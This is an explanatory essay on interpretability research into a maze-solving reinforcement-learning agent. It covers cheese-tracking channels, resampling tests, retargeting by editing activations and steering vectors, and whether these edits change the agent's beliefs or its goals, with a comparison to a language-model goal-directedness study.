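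*High level interpretability* (2023) tested maze networks of the same design using probes, which are small classifiers that try to read an object's location from a layer's activations. Even in an untrained network with random weights, probes that judged each position separately found the cheese more accurately than chance. In the middle and later layers, they did better on a network that had learned to go to the cheese than on the random network or on one that had learned to go to the top-right corner. Training therefore seems to preserve the cheese's location when the agent needs it. But a channel following the cheese is only weak evidence that the policy uses that channel.

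Grietzer found the first sign that channel 55 affects the policy by setting it to zero in dozens of mazes. The agent's attraction to the cheese became slightly but consistently weaker, and the rest of its behaviour seemed unchanged. The agent still sought the cheese, so it must also have been getting the cheese's location from somewhere else.

### Copying activations from another maze

Setting a channel to zero is a crude test. Zero is not a neutral value in a channel where most activations are about −0.2, and the later layers never received a grid full of zeros during training.

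*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends replacing activations with those from a different input, called resampling, rather than with zeros or their average. The resampled activations have the usual range and pattern of values but don't match the image the network is processing, so any change in behaviour should come from losing the information in the original activations. Using zeros or averages also removes the activations' normal variation, which can affect the network in unpredictable ways.

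Resampling can test the hypothesis that some activations matter only because of one property of the input. If this is true, activations from any other input with the same property should work just as well. The researcher makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows and checks whether the network still behaves as before.

Mini and colleagues hypothesised that the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's position in the picture. If so, copying the channels from another maze with cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, even if the walls are completely different. Copying them from a maze with cheese in a different place should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that place.

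They tested this as follows:

1. They computed the action probabilities with the mouse on each free square of a maze, A.
2. They generated another maze, B, with cheese in the same place, ran the network on it, and stored the activations of the eleven channels.
3. They ran the network on maze A again for each position of the mouse. At the chosen layer, they overwrote the eleven channels with the activations from B, left the other 117 alone, and let the network finish its calculation.
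4. They repeated the test with activations from a maze whose cheese could be anywhere.

The copied activations stay the same as the mouse moves around maze A, so the first prediction also requires that the channels carry no important information about the mouse's position.

The test needs both predictions because the first would hold even if the later layers did not use the eleven channels. Copying the channels from a maze with cheese in the same place would then change nothing.

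Both predictions seemed right in the mazes that the researchers drew. When they copied activations from a maze with cheese in the same place, the arrows showing the agent's preferred moves barely changed. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent went to that location if it was close to the top-right corner, but usually ignored it if it was far away. In most of the examples where that cheese was in the bottom right, the agent went towards the top right instead.

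### The effect at the decision square

Mini and colleagues also counted how often the copied activations changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

With 200 mazes, each figure has a standard error of two to four percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It shows that the channels influence the policy and that much of this influence depends on where the cheese is. But the second figure would be zero if the hypothesis were exactly right. Mini and colleagues concluded that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's location.

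The 40 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because even a perfect set of cheese channels would not change the action every time. The new location may lie along the same path from the decision square as the old one, or so far from the corner that the agent would ignore cheese there. The image the agent receives also still shows the real cheese, and the other 117 channels may encode its location.

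Mini and colleagues did not report two useful comparisons. One is how often the agent's most likely action changes when the real cheese moves to the new location. The other is the same count for eleven randomly chosen channels, which would show whether 11 per cent is unusually low.

### The average effect over the whole maze

They did include randomly chosen channels in a second measure, the average change in action probabilities across all free squares in each of 30 mazes.

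| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Changing the cheese's location makes a difference for the cheese-tracking channels but not for the others, which supports the researchers' choice of channels. Because cheese was the only source of reward in training, they had wondered whether most of the layer might depend on its location. This result suggests that most of the layer does not.

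The first column fits the hypothesis less well. Copying the cheese-tracking channels from a maze with cheese in the same place should have had almost no effect, but the change was 70 per cent as large as with randomly placed cheese, and larger than the change from copying random channels. Alex Turner found these results somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

Mini and colleagues' first explanation was that they had probably chosen channels with an unusually large effect on the policy. They compared channel 55 with the randomly chosen channel 52. Copying channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.18 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and by 0.31 per cent when it was elsewhere. Copying channel 52 changed them by 0.06 per cent in both cases.

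This could explain why the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect than the random ones, but not why they had any effect when the cheese stayed in the same place. If a channel depended only on the cheese's location, its activations would be the same in both mazes, and copying them would change nothing however strongly they influenced the policy. The large effect must therefore come partly from other information in the channels.

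The team's other explanation was that an average hides how the changes are distributed. If copying the activations completely reversed the agent's choice at one square in a hundred and had no effect elsewhere, the average change would be about 1 per cent. A change of about 1 per cent at every square would give the same average but hardly affect the agent's route. Looking only at the decision square avoids this problem, which may be why the two conditions differ by a factor of 3.6 there but only 1.4 in the average.

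A reader of the team's forum post suggested giving more weight to the squares where the agent spends more time. The policy's probabilities of moving from each square to its neighbours form a table, and multiplying this table by itself repeatedly shows where the agent is likely to end up. Comparing these results before and after copying the activations would give little weight to changes in rarely visited dead ends. The later paper kept the simple average.

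In the maze that the team used to illustrate the method, the average change was 0.2 per cent with cheese in the same place and 1.3 per cent with cheese elsewhere. This difference was much bigger than the average over 30 mazes. The team noted that another attempt on the same maze had given a higher figure.

Redwood Research acknowledges that its method cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, so even a perfect result would leave some questions open. For example, suppose the eleven channels affected the policy only through the cheese's distance from the top-right corner. Copying the channels between two mazes of the same size with cheese in the same place would still have no effect, because that distance would be the same in both.

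### Setting one activation by hand

If the later layers use the positive activations in channel 55 to locate the cheese, a positive activation somewhere else should attract the agent there. Turner had this idea but did not write down a prediction before trying it.

At every step the agent took, the researchers set the activation at one chosen position in channel 55's grid to +5.5 and let the network finish its calculation. With this intervention, called retargeting, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, but they set it to about nine times the value that cheese normally produces. They found this strength by trying different values on a single maze.

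The target can only be approximate, because a channel's grid is coarser than the maze.

They also tried replacing all of channel 55 with artificial values, +5.6 at the target and −0.2 everywhere else. This worked about as well as changing one activation, but made the real cheese slightly less attractive, presumably because it removed the positive activations at the cheese. The detailed pattern of negative values therefore seems to matter little. The next pair of convolutional layers first sets negative numbers to zero, so it cannot use them. They can still reach the third block through the residual addition, but show no sign of having much effect.

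Changing only channel 55 leaves the other ten channels with high activations at the real cheese, so the later layers receive conflicting information. Mini and colleagues point out that this conflict could have seriously damaged the network's ability to solve mazes if it had used the cheese to locate the top-right corner. But in their successful examples, the agent still found its way through the corridors to the new target.

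But retargeting often failed. In the first maze the team tried, it worked reliably in the top half but less well in the bottom half. In some other mazes, the agent's most likely path did not change, and in others it led to the top-right corner instead of the target. A member of the team guessed, without having counted, that editing about eleven activations could get the agent to the top-left corner of the largest mazes 50 per cent of the time and to the bottom-right corner 14 per cent of the time.

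### Measuring how well retargeting works

For their later paper, Mini and colleagues measured retargeting with the normalized path probability. Only one shortest path leads from the start to any square. If it has $t$ steps, and the policy $\pi$ gives probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ to the correct action at each step, then

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t \mid \pi) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

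The normalized path probability is the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking the correct action at each step along the path. For example, if those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on a three-step path, the agent has a 0.36 chance of taking all three correct actions. The normalized path probability is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.

Taking the root makes paths of different lengths comparable. Without it, the score would mostly reflect path length. With it, an agent that takes the correct action with probability 0.8 at every step scores 0.8 whether the target is five or fifty steps away.

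The researchers analysed 100 mazes, using each free square in turn as the target. They removed the cheese to make the results less variable, so these figures do not measure how well an edit competes with real cheese.

In 13×13 mazes, setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 gave an average normalized path probability of 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 raised it to 0.695. The researchers had tuned the strength of both edits for the best results, so a poor choice of strength for channel 55 is unlikely to explain the improvement.

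These figures are not success rates. If the agent takes the correct action with probability 0.647 at each of 20 steps, its chance of going straight to the target is

$$0.647^{20} \approx 0.00017$$

or about 1 in 6,000. With a probability of 0.695 at each step, the chance is about 1 in 1,400. The small difference between the two averages therefore corresponds to a fourfold difference in the chance of following a 20-step path without a mistake.

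The true success rate could be much higher, because the normalized path probability of 0.647 is an average over many targets and may vary between them. The average would be the same if half the targets had a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.344. The agent would then go straight to a target 20 steps away about 36 per cent of the time in the first half and almost never in the second, or about 18 per cent overall. An agent can also reach its target after pausing or taking a wrong turn, which this measure does not count. To find the success rate, the researchers would have to let the edited agent play and count how often it reached the target.

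### Targets far from the path to the corner

Retargeting worked less well for targets farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues edited seven of the eleven channels, the average normalized path probability was about 0.9 for targets on this path but below 0.3 for those 25 steps away from it. Retargeting also worked less well in larger mazes.

Part of this pattern would appear without the edits. Even with no cheese in the maze, the unedited agent tends to follow the path to the top right, so it is already likely to reach targets on that path. The researchers therefore divided the probability of reaching each target with the edit by the probability without it. On average, the edit made the agent more likely to reach the target at every distance from the path, even at distances where it rarely got there.

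The agent often ignores real cheese far from the top-right corner, so it should often ignore an artificial cheese signal there too. The failures therefore do not show that "cheese" is the wrong label for the channels. A better test of the edits is to compare them with real cheese in the same places.

### Why real cheese attracts the agent more strongly

When Mini and colleagues placed real cheese on each target square, the normalized path probability was higher than with any of their edits. They concluded that the network has ways of tracking the cheese beyond the eleven channels.

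No connection bypasses the layer, so any missing information about the cheese must be in its activations, most likely in the other 117 channels. In the resampling test, cheese location had no effect in randomly chosen channels, so this information may be weak or limited to a few channels. A channel could also mix information about the cheese with information about walls or paths, which would make it hard to recognise by eye.

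The edits may also be poor imitations of cheese. Real cheese affects several neighbouring activations and produces a different pattern in each channel. The edit to all eleven channels changed only one activation per channel and set all eleven to the same value. This edit might attract the agent less than real cheese does, even if the network had no other cheese channels.

Resampling could separate these explanations. An investigator could copy the activations of all eleven channels from a maze with cheese at the target into a maze without cheese, then compare the effect with that of placing real cheese at the target. The copied activations would be realistic, so if real cheese still attracted the agent more strongly, other channels would probably be responsible. Mini and colleagues published path probabilities only for the artificial edits and real cheese.

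### Why channels with the same label have different effects

Setting an activation in channel 88 has much the same effect as setting one in channel 55. Channel 42 also follows the cheese, but editing it seems to affect the agent only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner.

Ulisse Mini, another member of the team, used integrated gradients, the CoinRun team's attribution method, to examine how the later layers use these channels. The results suggested that the later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently. The team did not understand when channel 42 strongly affects the agent and could not reliably use it to control the agent.

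The label "cheese" describes what activates a channel, but the channel's effect depends on what the later layers do with it. In an invented example, one later activation could be

$$\max(0,\ a_{55})$$

and another could be

$$\max(0,\ a_{42} + 10b - 10)$$

where $b$ is 1 near the top-right corner and 0 elsewhere. The first responds to a positive activation in channel 55 anywhere in the maze. The second responds to channel 42 only near the corner, because elsewhere even an activation of 5.5 leaves the sum below zero. Both channels would look the same in a display that showed only where their activations were high.

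In a comment on the forum post, one member of the team similarly wrote that channels 42 and 88 each seem to start a separate computation that encourages the agent to go to the cheese, under slightly different conditions. This fits the team's view that several influences shape the agent's behaviour, each active in different situations. But the evidence comes mainly from looking at individual mazes, and the team did not identify the conditions.

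Channel 42 may be linked to the top-right corner, and the cheese's distance from that corner was the best predictor of whether the agent would reach the cheese. If channel 42 is partly responsible for the effect of that distance, copying in its activations from mazes with cheese elsewhere should weaken the effect. Mini and colleagues do not report such a test. The seven channels they call "effective" for retargeting do not include 7, 42, 44 or 99.

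### Redundant, distributed and retargetable

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. They are redundant in that several channels contain the cheese's location, and setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakens cheese-seeking. This does not show that each channel could replace the others, because channel 42 has a different effect from channel 55, and the team did not report removing ten of the channels to see whether the remaining one was enough.

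At least eleven channels, and probably more, carry information about the cheese's location. Deleting one channel, as the CoinRun team in effect did with its buzzsaw feature, would therefore be a poor way to stop this agent from seeking cheese. Randomly chosen channels showed no sign of this information in the resampling test, however, so it is not spread evenly across the layer.

The edits that retarget the agent work best near a path it already tends to take, and the paper itself describes this control as partial. Not all trained agents can be controlled this way. In *Searching for Goals*, similar attempts to redirect an agent in the more complex game Craftax by changing its activations failed.

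The "goal" in these goal representations is the square with the cheese, so the channels represent a location. *High level interpretability* points out that finding an object's location represented inside a network does not show whether the agent is trying to reach the object or avoid it. Retargeting resolves this for this agent, because a positive activation draws it towards the chosen place. It is still disputed whether the channels are part of the agent's motivation or only its information about where the cheese is.

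The eleven channels also don't explain why the agent is drawn to the top right, where it often goes when retargeting fails. The probes in *High level interpretability* didn't help explain this, because they could find the top-right location in every network tested, including the one with random weights.

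## Steering vectors, and whether they change a goal or hide an object

Retargeting changes a few channels that the investigators picked out by eye. A steering vector changes all 128 channels together, so nobody has to work out which ones matter. To make one, Mini and colleagues ran the network on two pictures that differed in one respect and took the difference between the two sets of activations. In later forward passes, they added this difference to the activations or subtracted it. The term "steering vector" comes from earlier work on language models.

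The team presented these edits as changes to the agent's goals. But an agent may stop going to the cheese because the cheese no longer attracts it, or because it no longer detects the cheese. Its path through the maze could be the same in both cases.

### The cheese vector

The cheese vector is the difference that a piece of cheese makes to the activations. The team drew a maze with the cheese and again without it, leaving the mouse on its start square both times. Let $A(m, c, s)$ stand for the layer's 32,768 activations in a maze with layout $m$, cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $s$. Then

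$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the start square and $\varnothing$ means that there is no cheese. At every step the mouse took in that maze, they replaced the activations with

$$A'(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}$$

and let the network finish its calculation. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. The team tried to find better values of $\alpha$, but they made no appreciable difference.

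In their forum post, Mini and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary layer that has only two activations. If these are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Suppose the mouse later reaches the top-right corner, where the activations would normally be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the network computes its action from those numbers.

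On the start square, subtracting the difference that the cheese makes from the activations with cheese leaves exactly the activations without cheese. No connection bypasses this layer, so the agent must then act as it would in a maze with no cheese.

Once the mouse moves, however, the subtraction is no longer exact, because the team went on using the vector from the start square. Let $d(s)$ be the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at $s$, so that $v_{\text{cheese}} = d(s_0)$. Subtracting the vector gives

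$$A(m, c, s) - v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, \varnothing, s) + \big(d(s) - d(s_0)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the error. An activation contributes to it only if it depends on both the cheese and the mouse.

Because of the network's layout, an object in the middle of the picture affects a block about ten positions wide in each channel, which corresponds to about 16 squares in the largest mazes. If the cheese is further than that from both the mouse and the start square, horizontally or vertically, subtracting the vector is exactly the same as removing the cheese. At shorter distances, and in most smaller mazes, the algebra isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

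### What subtracting it does

At the decision squares of 100 mazes, the team measured the probability that the agent gives to the first step towards the cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered this probability sharply. In a few mazes it rose by a tiny amount, which the team took to be noise. Adding the vector did not affect the probabilities.

Almost any disturbance might make an agent worse at finding cheese, so the team also added random numbers about as large as those in the cheese vector. This made the agent's behaviour somewhat incoherent, whereas when the cheese vector was subtracted, the agent still found its way through the maze and mostly headed for the top right.

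Random numbers are a harsh comparison, though, because they lack the cheese vector's structure. The cheese can change only part of each channel, and it changes related channels together. A real cheese vector from a different maze is a fairer comparison. The team took the vector from the maze with seed 0 and subtracted it in the maze with seed 3, where it had no effect. Subtracting a vector of this size and kind therefore doesn't disrupt the network by itself, and the effect depends on whether the vector matches the maze.

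For a steering vector to work in another maze, it has to come from a maze with cheese in nearly the same place. The vector from seed 0 also worked in seed 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position. Vectors often still worked when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction, but not further. A shift of two squares is only a little more than one position in a channel's grid, so the activations that the vector changes would still largely overlap with those that the cheese affects.

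Activations in channel 55 suggest why a vector from the wrong maze has so little effect. They are about 0.8 higher at the cheese than elsewhere. Subtracting this difference at the cheese leaves roughly −0.2, the usual value for an empty square. A vector from the wrong maze subtracts it at an empty square instead, leaving about −1.0, which the next pair of layers treats the same as −0.2.

The cheese vector depends on position, unlike the CoinRun team's buzzsaw edit, which weakened the network's response to buzzsaws anywhere on the screen. Turner initially gave a 70 per cent chance that steering vectors would perform at least as well as that edit. In early March 2023 he lowered it to 40 per cent because he realised that buzzsaws move across the picture, then raised it to 60 per cent a few days later because of further results.

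Turner also tried the method on the other maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He predicted beforehand, with 80 per cent confidence, that it would visibly work on at least seven of the fourteen. It worked on every agent that ever went out of its way to get cheese, although the result for *n* = 2 was ambiguous because that agent rarely did so. With *n* = 14, the edited agent weakly avoided the cheese, and Turner suggested that subtracting a smaller multiple of the vector might work better. He judged these results from drawings of the agents' preferred moves and did not count successes over many mazes.

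### Grietzer's hiding hypothesis

Turner and Udell, who wrote the forum post, credit Peli Grietzer with the hypothesis that the vector locally blinds the agent to cheese. Subtracting it would signal to the later layers that nothing is at that location. Adding it would strengthen the cheese signal there, but this would make no difference if the network had already detected the cheese.

That explanation accounts for the lack of effect from adding the vector better than the idea that the vector controls how much the agent wants cheese. The unedited agent often passes the cheese by, so it could have sought cheese more often. If the vector controlled the strength of a desire, adding it should have made the agent go to the cheese in some of those cases. The comparison is not conclusive, because a network could also have an upper limit on how strongly it responds to a desire.

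The hypothesis also predicts that a vector will work in any maze with cheese in the same place, as it did in seed 795. A general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is, so the transfer results count against a single, maze-wide desire. They cannot distinguish a signal meaning "there is cheese at this place" from one meaning "go to this place", because the network still stores information by position at this layer and both signals would be equally local.

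The most direct test is to compare an edited agent in a maze that has cheese to an unedited agent in the same maze with the cheese removed. If the vector only hides the cheese, the two agents should prefer the same moves on every square.

They did in the mazes with seeds 0 and 12, but not in the maze with seed 7. Mini and colleagues say that such exceptions occurred in a few mazes, and conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. They did not publish a count of how many mazes passed the test.

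The exceptions are weak evidence that the vector changes a motive. The error term $d(s) - d(s_0)$ accounts for the whole difference between the two conditions at this layer, so the exceptions show that the effect of the cheese on the activations depends on where the mouse is. This could happen if the layer had begun to compute how much to pursue the cheese, but also if the mouse and the cheese affected some of the same activations. For example, if the cheese produced a weaker signal when the mouse was beside it, the vector from the start square would subtract too much, and later layers would receive a pattern that matched neither an empty square nor one with cheese.

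The hiding hypothesis also predicts that adding the vector in a maze with no cheese will make the network respond as if cheese were present. On the start square, the response must be exactly the same as with cheese. The published figures for adding the vector come from mazes that already had cheese, where the hypothesis predicts no effect.

### The top-right vector

A sceptical colleague told Turner that if steering vectors were as useful as he thought, the team should have found more than one in the maze network. Turner had tried and failed to find others in January 2023. He now decided that if he couldn't find another within a day, he would become much more pessimistic about the method. His first new idea worked, though he had given it a 30 per cent chance.

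The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. The highest, rightmost square that the mouse can reach is not always in the extreme top-right corner of the maze's grid. When it is closer to that corner, the agent is more strongly drawn to the top right. Turner therefore took a maze $m$ and made a second version, $m'$, by opening a path to the extreme corner. He left the mouse on the start square and the cheese where it was, and computed

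$$v_{\text{top-right}} = A(m', c, s_0) - A(m, c, s_0)$$

The paper gives two conflicting versions of this calculation. An appendix subtracts the original maze from the modified one, as above. The formula in the main text subtracts in the opposite order and also removes the cheese from the modified maze:

$$A(m, c, s_0) - A(m', \varnothing, s_0)$$

Adding and subtracting $A(m', c, s_0)$ shows that this equals the modified maze's cheese vector minus the top-right vector. Adding it would therefore both add a cheese vector and subtract the top-right vector, and neither edit had an effect in the team's experiments. The order in the appendix is the one that fits the results, and it matches Turner's description of the procedure.

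Adding the top-right vector in 100 mazes made the agent more likely at the decision square to take the path to the top-right corner. It also changed where the agent ended up in some mazes. In one of them, the agent settled towards the bottom right without the vector but went to the extreme top right with it.

The effect varied with the vector's strength, the maze size and the seed. In seed 0, the vector had little effect at half strength and a strong effect at full strength. At five times full strength, it still sent the agent up the rightmost column, but at twenty times the agent became much more likely to move down or left. The effect was usually weaker in smaller mazes, and in seed 1 the vector changed nothing.

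Adding the top-right vector made the agent more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why. The cheese vector affects the agent's behavior when subtracted but not when added. The table shows what each edit does to the activations while the mouse is on the start square.

| Edit | Resulting activations on the start square | Effect on the agent |
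|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | those of the same maze without cheese | goes to the cheese much less often |
| Add the cheese vector | the cheese makes twice its usual difference | none |
| Add the top-right vector | those of the maze with a path to the corner | goes to the top right more often |
| Subtract the top-right vector | those of neither maze | none |

In both effective edits, the network receives activations that a real picture could have produced, and the agent behaves much as if it had seen that picture. This suggests that Grietzer's hypothesis might extend to the top-right vector. Adding the vector may make the network respond as though there were an open path to the corner. Subtracting it would then signal that there is no such path, which is already true in the original maze.

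Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks the priority of going to the top right, and that adding the vector raises this priority. That would explain why adding the vector works, but subtracting it should then have had the opposite effect. To compare the two explanations, an investigator could open the path in the picture and check whether the agent prefers the same moves as when the vector is added to the original maze. This test would be the counterpart of removing the cheese from the picture.

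How the top-right vector transfers between mazes also suggests that it depends on position. The vector from seed 0 drew the agent to the corner in seed 2. In seed 28, its effect was more like "go up and then right", and the agent did not quite reach the corner. When Turner used a vector from the small maze with seed 1 in the much larger maze with seed 60, the agent navigated competently to the middle. Small mazes fill only part of the grid and have padding around them, so the top-right corner of a small maze can have the same grid position as the middle of a large one. If the vector had strengthened a general goal of reaching the top-right corner, the agent should have gone to the corner of the larger maze.

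The team also added the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector. In the mazes they showed, the agent ignored the cheese and was drawn to the corner. They were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other, and Turner thought this suggested that researchers might be able to combine many such vectors. A simpler reason to expect this result in this network is that each vector mainly changes activations near its own object, so if the cheese is far from the corner, the two vectors mostly change different activations.

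### A belief about the cheese, or a motive to seek it?

A reader of the forum post raised the same question about channel 55, asking why the team regarded it as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader pointed out that when someone moves the cheese, the agent's belief about its location should change, and channel 55 changes in this way.

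Grietzer replied that the different cheese-tracking channels seem to start separate computations, and suggested thinking of each channel as a perceptual gate to one of them. On this view, the channel itself is perceptual, and the motive lies in the computation it starts.

Turner replied that a motive must ultimately consist of parts that are not themselves motives. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's calculation that attracts the agent to some area of the maze, which moves with the cheese when there is any. Channel 55 belongs to this part, so changing the channel changes part of the motivation. He expected researchers who traced any motive down to simple operations to be tempted to ask where the real motive was, because each step would look like mere bookkeeping.

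Turner is right that a network can have a desire even if no single channel looks like one. But his definition makes it hard to say what would count as changing a belief without changing a motive. Removing the cheese from the image also changes channel 55, and on the start square this produces exactly the same activations as subtracting the cheese vector. Few people would say that removing a mouse's cheese changes what the mouse wants. If subtracting the vector does change the agent's goal, the two cases must differ in something other than the activations that reach the later layers.

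The definition fits retargeting better, since a retargeted agent often walks to an empty square that the investigator chose. But the reader's interpretation can also explain this, because an agent that falsely believed there was cheese on that square would go there too.

A commenter accepted that motives reduce to simpler parts and that changing the agent's belief about the cheese redirects it, but doubted that the approach would work with more capable agents. In the maze, believing that cheese is at a certain place leads fairly directly to going there, but an agent that makes complicated plans has no such reliable link between belief and action. To make such an agent put red balls in a blue basket by changing only its beliefs, an investigator would have to find, for every situation, false beliefs that would lead it to do so given its existing aims. The commenter would reserve the word "values"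 for parts that an investigator could edit to get this kind of behaviour directly, such as a utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome, although trained agents may not contain anything like that.

The team agreed that redirecting an agent in this way was probably impractical for very advanced AI. They said they were more interested in how training produces motives and what they look like inside a network. The disagreement was therefore more about which discoveries would still be useful in other agents than about what the maze agent does.

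### Repeating the subtraction at other layers

Linda Linsefors, another reader, asked whether the team had tried the subtraction elsewhere in the network. She expected it to work almost anywhere and was fairly sure that it stopped the agent from seeing the cheese. Subtracting at the input would only remove the cheese's pixels from the picture, and she expected much the same at later layers, as long as the network was still mainly decoding the picture. If so, the layer where the method stopped working would be where the agent had started to plan its moves.

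When the mouse is on the start square, it follows from the algebra that subtracting the vector gives the same result as removing the cheese, at any layer through which all the information has to pass. Success there is therefore not evidence about whether the layer represents beliefs or motives. Layers can differ in how well the vector works after the mouse has moved.

At the input, the error is zero unless the mouse and the cheese overlap in the picture. It can grow in later layers, as more activations depend on both the mouse and the cheese, and it could be large near the output. If the cheese makes the agent more likely to move right from the start square, a vector computed near the output would mostly contain a preference for moving right. Subtracting that vector when the cheese was to the mouse's left would reduce the wrong preference.

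Repeating the experiment at every layer would therefore show roughly where the network combines the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The network might not start planning there, since it could work out that the cheese is to the left of the mouse without considering any route through the maze. The layer where subtraction fails would be a good place to look for planning, but researchers would still have to test whether its activations represent future moves. Mini and colleagues published results for only one layer.

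### Judging an agent against its own map

Turner and several colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2-XL, in May 2023. Later work on language models reconstructs what an agent represents about its surroundings and checks whether its actions make sense given that representation. This provides a way to distinguish an agent that has mistaken beliefs from one that isn't pursuing the goal.

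Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a complete grid as text and moved an agent towards a goal square, one step at a time. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The predictions for all the squares formed a map of what the model appeared to represent.

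The classifier decoded about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and often missed walls, but its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. The researchers worked out the best moves on both the true grid and the decoded map, and compared each set with the model's moves.

On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's actions were optimal on its decoded map. Of the actions that were not optimal on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures reflect an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

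That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a mistake would fit an inaccurate map by chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so chance matches should be common. The share was 88.4 per cent in grids with few obstacles but 37.4 per cent in grids with no loops, which are the most like the mouse's mazes. The true grid also accounted for more of the model's actions overall, about 87 per cent on average across the grid sizes. The decoded maps did better than the true grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also lets more moves count as optimal.

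The study has little evidence that the model acts on the information in these maps. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the classifier read them, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. In the maze network, editing a single layer clearly changes what the agent does, but nobody has compared its actions with a decoded map of the maze.

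The model also behaved in ways that look more like a competing motive than a false belief. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of its runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, where two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. They did not decode maps for these grids, so a mistaken representation of the layout could still partly explain the behaviour.

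A similar method could test whether an edit to the maze agent hides the cheese or changes the agent's goal. An investigator would train a classifier to locate the cheese from the activations of a layer after the edited one, then apply the edit. Suppose the agent then ignored the cheese. If the classifier could no longer locate it, the edit would have hidden the cheese. If the classifier still located it correctly, the edit would have changed something closer to a motive. The investigator would also need to show that later layers use the information the classifier reads, because the edit might otherwise have hidden the cheese from the policy while leaving a trace that the policy doesn't use.

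The full cheese vector is a poor candidate for this experiment because it removes every trace of the cheese on the start square, so no classifier could find the cheese afterwards. A better vector would come from pairs of mazes with cheese in the same place, where the agent goes to the cheese in one maze and ignores it in the other. Averaging the activation differences over many pairs should cancel out most of the wall details. If subtracting that average made the agent ignore cheese that the classifier could still find, including cheese in places that none of the pairs had used, that would be good reason to call the effect a change of goal.

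## Channels near the output that say which way to go

The cheese-tracking channels, about halfway through the maze network, hold the location of the cheese. The later layers must combine that location with the walls and the mouse's position to choose a direction. Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked for that direction in the last convolutional layer, just before the dense layers. Betley wanted to learn why the same mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

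### Two mazes that differ by one wall

Betley drew two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in the first maze and right in the second. If a channel has the same activations in both mazes, it carries no information about which move is correct. It might carry that information if its activations differ a lot between the two mazes compared with how much they vary across random mazes.

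The mouse and the cheese are in the same places in both mazes, so the activations of a channel that tracked only the cheese's position should barely change. But moving a wall can change the routes to both the corner and the cheese, so we cannot tell from this pair which route a channel tracks.

Channel 121 had the strongest effect. Betley added up all its activations. Ignoring their exact positions loses little information, because activations at this point in the network are never negative and are high only around the mouse. Rotating both mazes by quarter turns gave eight pictures. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two pictures where the way to the cheese led up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

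The ten channels with the largest effects all seemed to stand for one or two directions. Channel 73 was "right", channel 112 was "left", and channels 17 and 123 were "down". Channel 21 seemed to mean "down or left": its sum was between 22.8 and 34.5 in four pictures and below 1 in the other four. Betley checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the other eight labels rest on a handful of pictures. (Each layer numbers its channels separately, so channel 7 on this list, labeled "up or right", is not the cheese-tracking channel 7.)

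The check of channel 121 used 2,000 random 25×25 mazes, half of them with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 training region. The mouse stood on a random square from which it could move up. A high sum was associated with the cheese being up from the mouse in both groups of mazes, but the association was much stronger when the cheese was in the training region. There, if the sum was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up from the mouse.

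### Where "the cheese is up" fails

On many squares, the way to the cheese is also the way to the corner. Betley therefore placed the mouse on the decision square, where the two paths split, and kept only mazes in which the channel's sum was above 30. The table gives percentages of those mazes, with 1,000 mazes in each column for channel 121.

| When the sum is above 30 | Channel 121 (up), cheese in training region | Channel 121 (up), cheese elsewhere | Channel 73 (right), cheese in training region | Channel 73 (right), cheese elsewhere |
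|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese is that way | 99.5 | 39.1 | 98 | 33 |
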